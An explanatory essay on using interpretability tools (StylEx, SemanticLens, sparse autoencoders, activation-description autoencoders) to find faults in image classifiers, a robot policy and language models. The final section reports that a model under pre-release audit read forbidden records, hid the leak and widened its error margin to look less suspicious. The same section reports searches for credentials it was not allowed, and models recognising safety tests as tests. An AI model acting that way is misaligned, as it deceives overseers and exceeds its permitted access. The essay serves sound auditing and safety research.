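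If someone suspects that the type of x-ray machine is influencing a classifier, and the hospital has recorded the type, they can easily check by comparing the classifier's outputs for bedside and standard images of patients with similar conditions. StylEx is most useful before anyone has thought to check the machine type.

### Neurons in a searchable space

For each neuron in the model under examination, SemanticLens collects the roughly 30 pictures that activate it most strongly and crops each to the part relevant to that neuron (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*). It passes the crops through a second model, such as CLIP, and averages the resulting vectors. The average gives the neuron a position in the second model's latent space, where a user can search for it with a phrase.

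If the user types "watermark", SemanticLens takes each neuron's cosine similarity to that phrase, subtracts its similarity to an empty phrase, and lists the neurons with the highest differences first. A separate calculation estimates each neuron's relevance, meaning how much it contributes to the score for a class.

The user can also list valid and spurious concepts for a class and see which relevant neurons match neither list. This partly avoids CB-SLICE's problem with missing concepts, because unexplained neurons remain visible. Dreyer and colleagues inspected such neurons for the class "ox" in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and found ones for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appear in the training pictures of oxen.

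To test whether this mattered, they generated pictures without an ox. A palm tree, a cart or a person alone rarely produced an "ox" score as high as a real ox did. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the model's top five answers more than half the time. This is a troubling fault, although being in the top five doesn't mean "ox" would have been the model's final answer.

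### The skin-lesion audit

Dreyer and colleagues also audited VGG-16, a standard network, trained on a public collection of photographs to separate melanoma from other skin lesions. They took their list of valid concepts from the rule dermatologists use to spot melanoma, which covers features such as asymmetry and a ragged border. The spurious concepts, drawn from earlier research, included rulers, plasters, hair and reddened skin.

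The search found neurons for a measuring scale, a blue plaster and red skin. The plaster and red-skin neurons contributed strongly to the answer "other", and the scale contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The researchers then tried two repairs. In one, they pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. In the other, they removed training pictures that contained the cues and retrained the network with artificial versions of the cues added at random.

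Both repairs improved accuracy on pictures without the cues, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. A harder test added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean pictures. The pruned network remained highly sensitive to these additions, and the red tint still reduced its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity, in line with Enouen and Galhotra's finding that deleting a concept is often not enough.

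The relevance score suggested that the network treated red skin as evidence for "other", so a user relying on the score alone would have expected adding red to a lesion from that class to push the network towards the right answer. Instead, accuracy fell. The tint may have acted through different neurons, or the score may not reflect how the network responds to redness in general.

Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute behind SemanticLens, describes the method as working without human intervention. The neurons' positions need no human labels, but in the audit people supplied the lists of concepts and chose what to remove. Because the spurious concepts were already known from earlier papers, a much simpler test was also available, pasting a ruler into clean pictures to see whether the answers change. Dreyer and colleagues did this to evaluate their repairs. SemanticLens helped locate the neurons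 and training pictures involved, but this case doesn't show that it was needed to find the fault.

### Robot runs that end in failure

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (October 2026), Rogers, Lin and Brown used an SAE to study OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They ran it 500 times in a simulator on ten household tasks, such as putting a book in a rack, and it succeeded 51.6% of the time. Nobody had planted the failures, but the simulator recorded every outcome, so the researchers could count false alarms as well as successful warnings.

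A simple classifier trained on the SAE features, averaged over the previous 40 steps, predicted failure with a score of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier trained on the original activations scored 0.80. The SAE therefore kept the information that predicts failure but barely improved the prediction.

A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. To estimate when recovery became impossible, Rogers and colleagues restarted the model four times from each saved moment in every failed run. They defined the point of no return as the first saved moment after which no restart succeeded, including restarts from that moment itself. The table shows the results of triggering the alarm at different predicted probabilities of failure.

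| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with a warning in time | Median time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

With the 70% threshold and the model's usual success rate, 100 runs would produce about 27 timely warnings and 13 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an interruption does.

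The researchers also looked for features associated with failure by examining the 30 runs in which each feature was most active. For feature 480, 29 of these runs failed. The runs came from four different tasks, and in many of them the robot had stalled next to the object it was supposed to move. A vision-language model described what happened as each feature became active, and these descriptions predicted the feature's activity in new clips better than shuffled descriptions did (0.76 against 0.58).

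Three other features also had 29 failures in their top 30 runs, but all of those runs came from one task, putting two coffee pots on a stove. The robot failed at that task 88% of the time, so 30 runs would typically include about 26 failures anyway. Those features may just respond to the coffee pots. The SAE also used activations from the model's first layer, which probably reflect what the camera shows more than how the model plans its movements.

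Rogers and colleagues describe the features as markers of failure rather than causes, and they did not change the model. An engineer could probably have found the same pattern as feature 480 by measuring how long the robot stayed still. The feature could still save time by grouping similar failures, much as SAEfarer does for news articles.

### Language models compared through shared features

Wu and Che tested their reference feature atlas mainly on planted objectives, but they also used it to look for differences that nobody had planted. In July 2026, they reported training one dictionary of 65,536 features on Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 together. They then fitted a linear map that expresses a fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, in terms of the same features. An auditor can therefore reuse the existing feature descriptions instead of writing new ones for each model.

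The shared features described Qwen poorly. When Wu and Che replaced its activations with the atlas's reconstruction, its next-token predictions changed about seven times as much as they did when Qwen was among the models used to build the dictionary. The separate SAE for what the atlas missed contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights.

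To test whether these features affected Qwen's answers, they suppressed the corresponding direction while the model was writing. Qwen's refusal rate on one set of political prompts fell from 100% to 64%. On another set, the share of answers framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Results on a hundred prompts about mathematics, recipes and other unrelated subjects were essentially unchanged. This is good evidence that the direction influences political answers, but weaker evidence that it is specific to this framing, because the comparison prompts were not political.

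The finding also depends on which models are compared. Wu and Che acknowledge that the atlas might have included these features if the set had contained models closer to Qwen. A fault that all the reference models share would look normal. The theme was not unique to Qwen, since Mistral, compared with its own set of four models, also had features about public order that the atlas missed, including the refusal of protest permits.

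Qwen refused every prompt in one of the test sets before anyone changed its activations, so an auditor who asked it political questions would have noticed the behaviour without an atlas. The features provided a possible explanation and a way to change the behaviour temporarily, but Wu and Che did not repair it permanently.

### Inspections before a release

A laboratory that inspects a model before releasing it can still change it. The AI company Anthropic described such work in its April 2026 system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers examined which SAE features were active at each step in records of unwanted actions, mostly by earlier versions of the model. They also used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

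In one case, a model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on something else, the model wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted it without disclosing the leak and widened the margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the query, so Anthropic concluded that the leak was probably an accident. Features related to avoiding suspicion were active while the model was hiding the leak.

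A careful reader could have caught the cover-up without an SAE, because the model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features are more informative about the original query, where the text gives no sign of intent. But the conclusion about that query rests on features being inactive, and an SAE may have no feature for the relevant intention. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model, but that doesn't establish that inspecting the features removed it.

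The researchers sometimes checked a feature by adding or subtracting its direction, and the results showed that a feature's name can be misleading. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active when the model searched for passwords and other credentials it was not supposed to have. Subtracting the direction made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue more often. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. Deleting the feature to fix the behavior might therefore also weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

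Anthropic also tried to explain why some unwanted actions became more common later in training. The researchers found it hard to trace the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed as training went on. In some cases, they found the source by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour. A text search takes so little effort that it makes sense for a laboratory with access to the data to try it first.

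Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports another fault that the researchers traced to training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the cause wasn't clear from the answers. To investigate, the researchers used the tool that describes activations in sentences. One copy of the language model writes a description, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from it, and training rewards an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions helped the researchers find the data responsible. The announcement doesn't say what they changed afterward, or whether they had tried an ordinary search of the data.

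The same tool affected how Anthropic interprets its safety tests. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that the model had recognised the situation as a test, although it never wrote this in its answers. In real conversations, fewer than 1% did. If the descriptions are right, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. But the descriptions are sometimes wrong. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that did not occur in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

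None of these cases gives a rate of missed faults, but Anthropic also tested the tool on a model with a planted motive. Without access to the training data, an auditor with the tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools.
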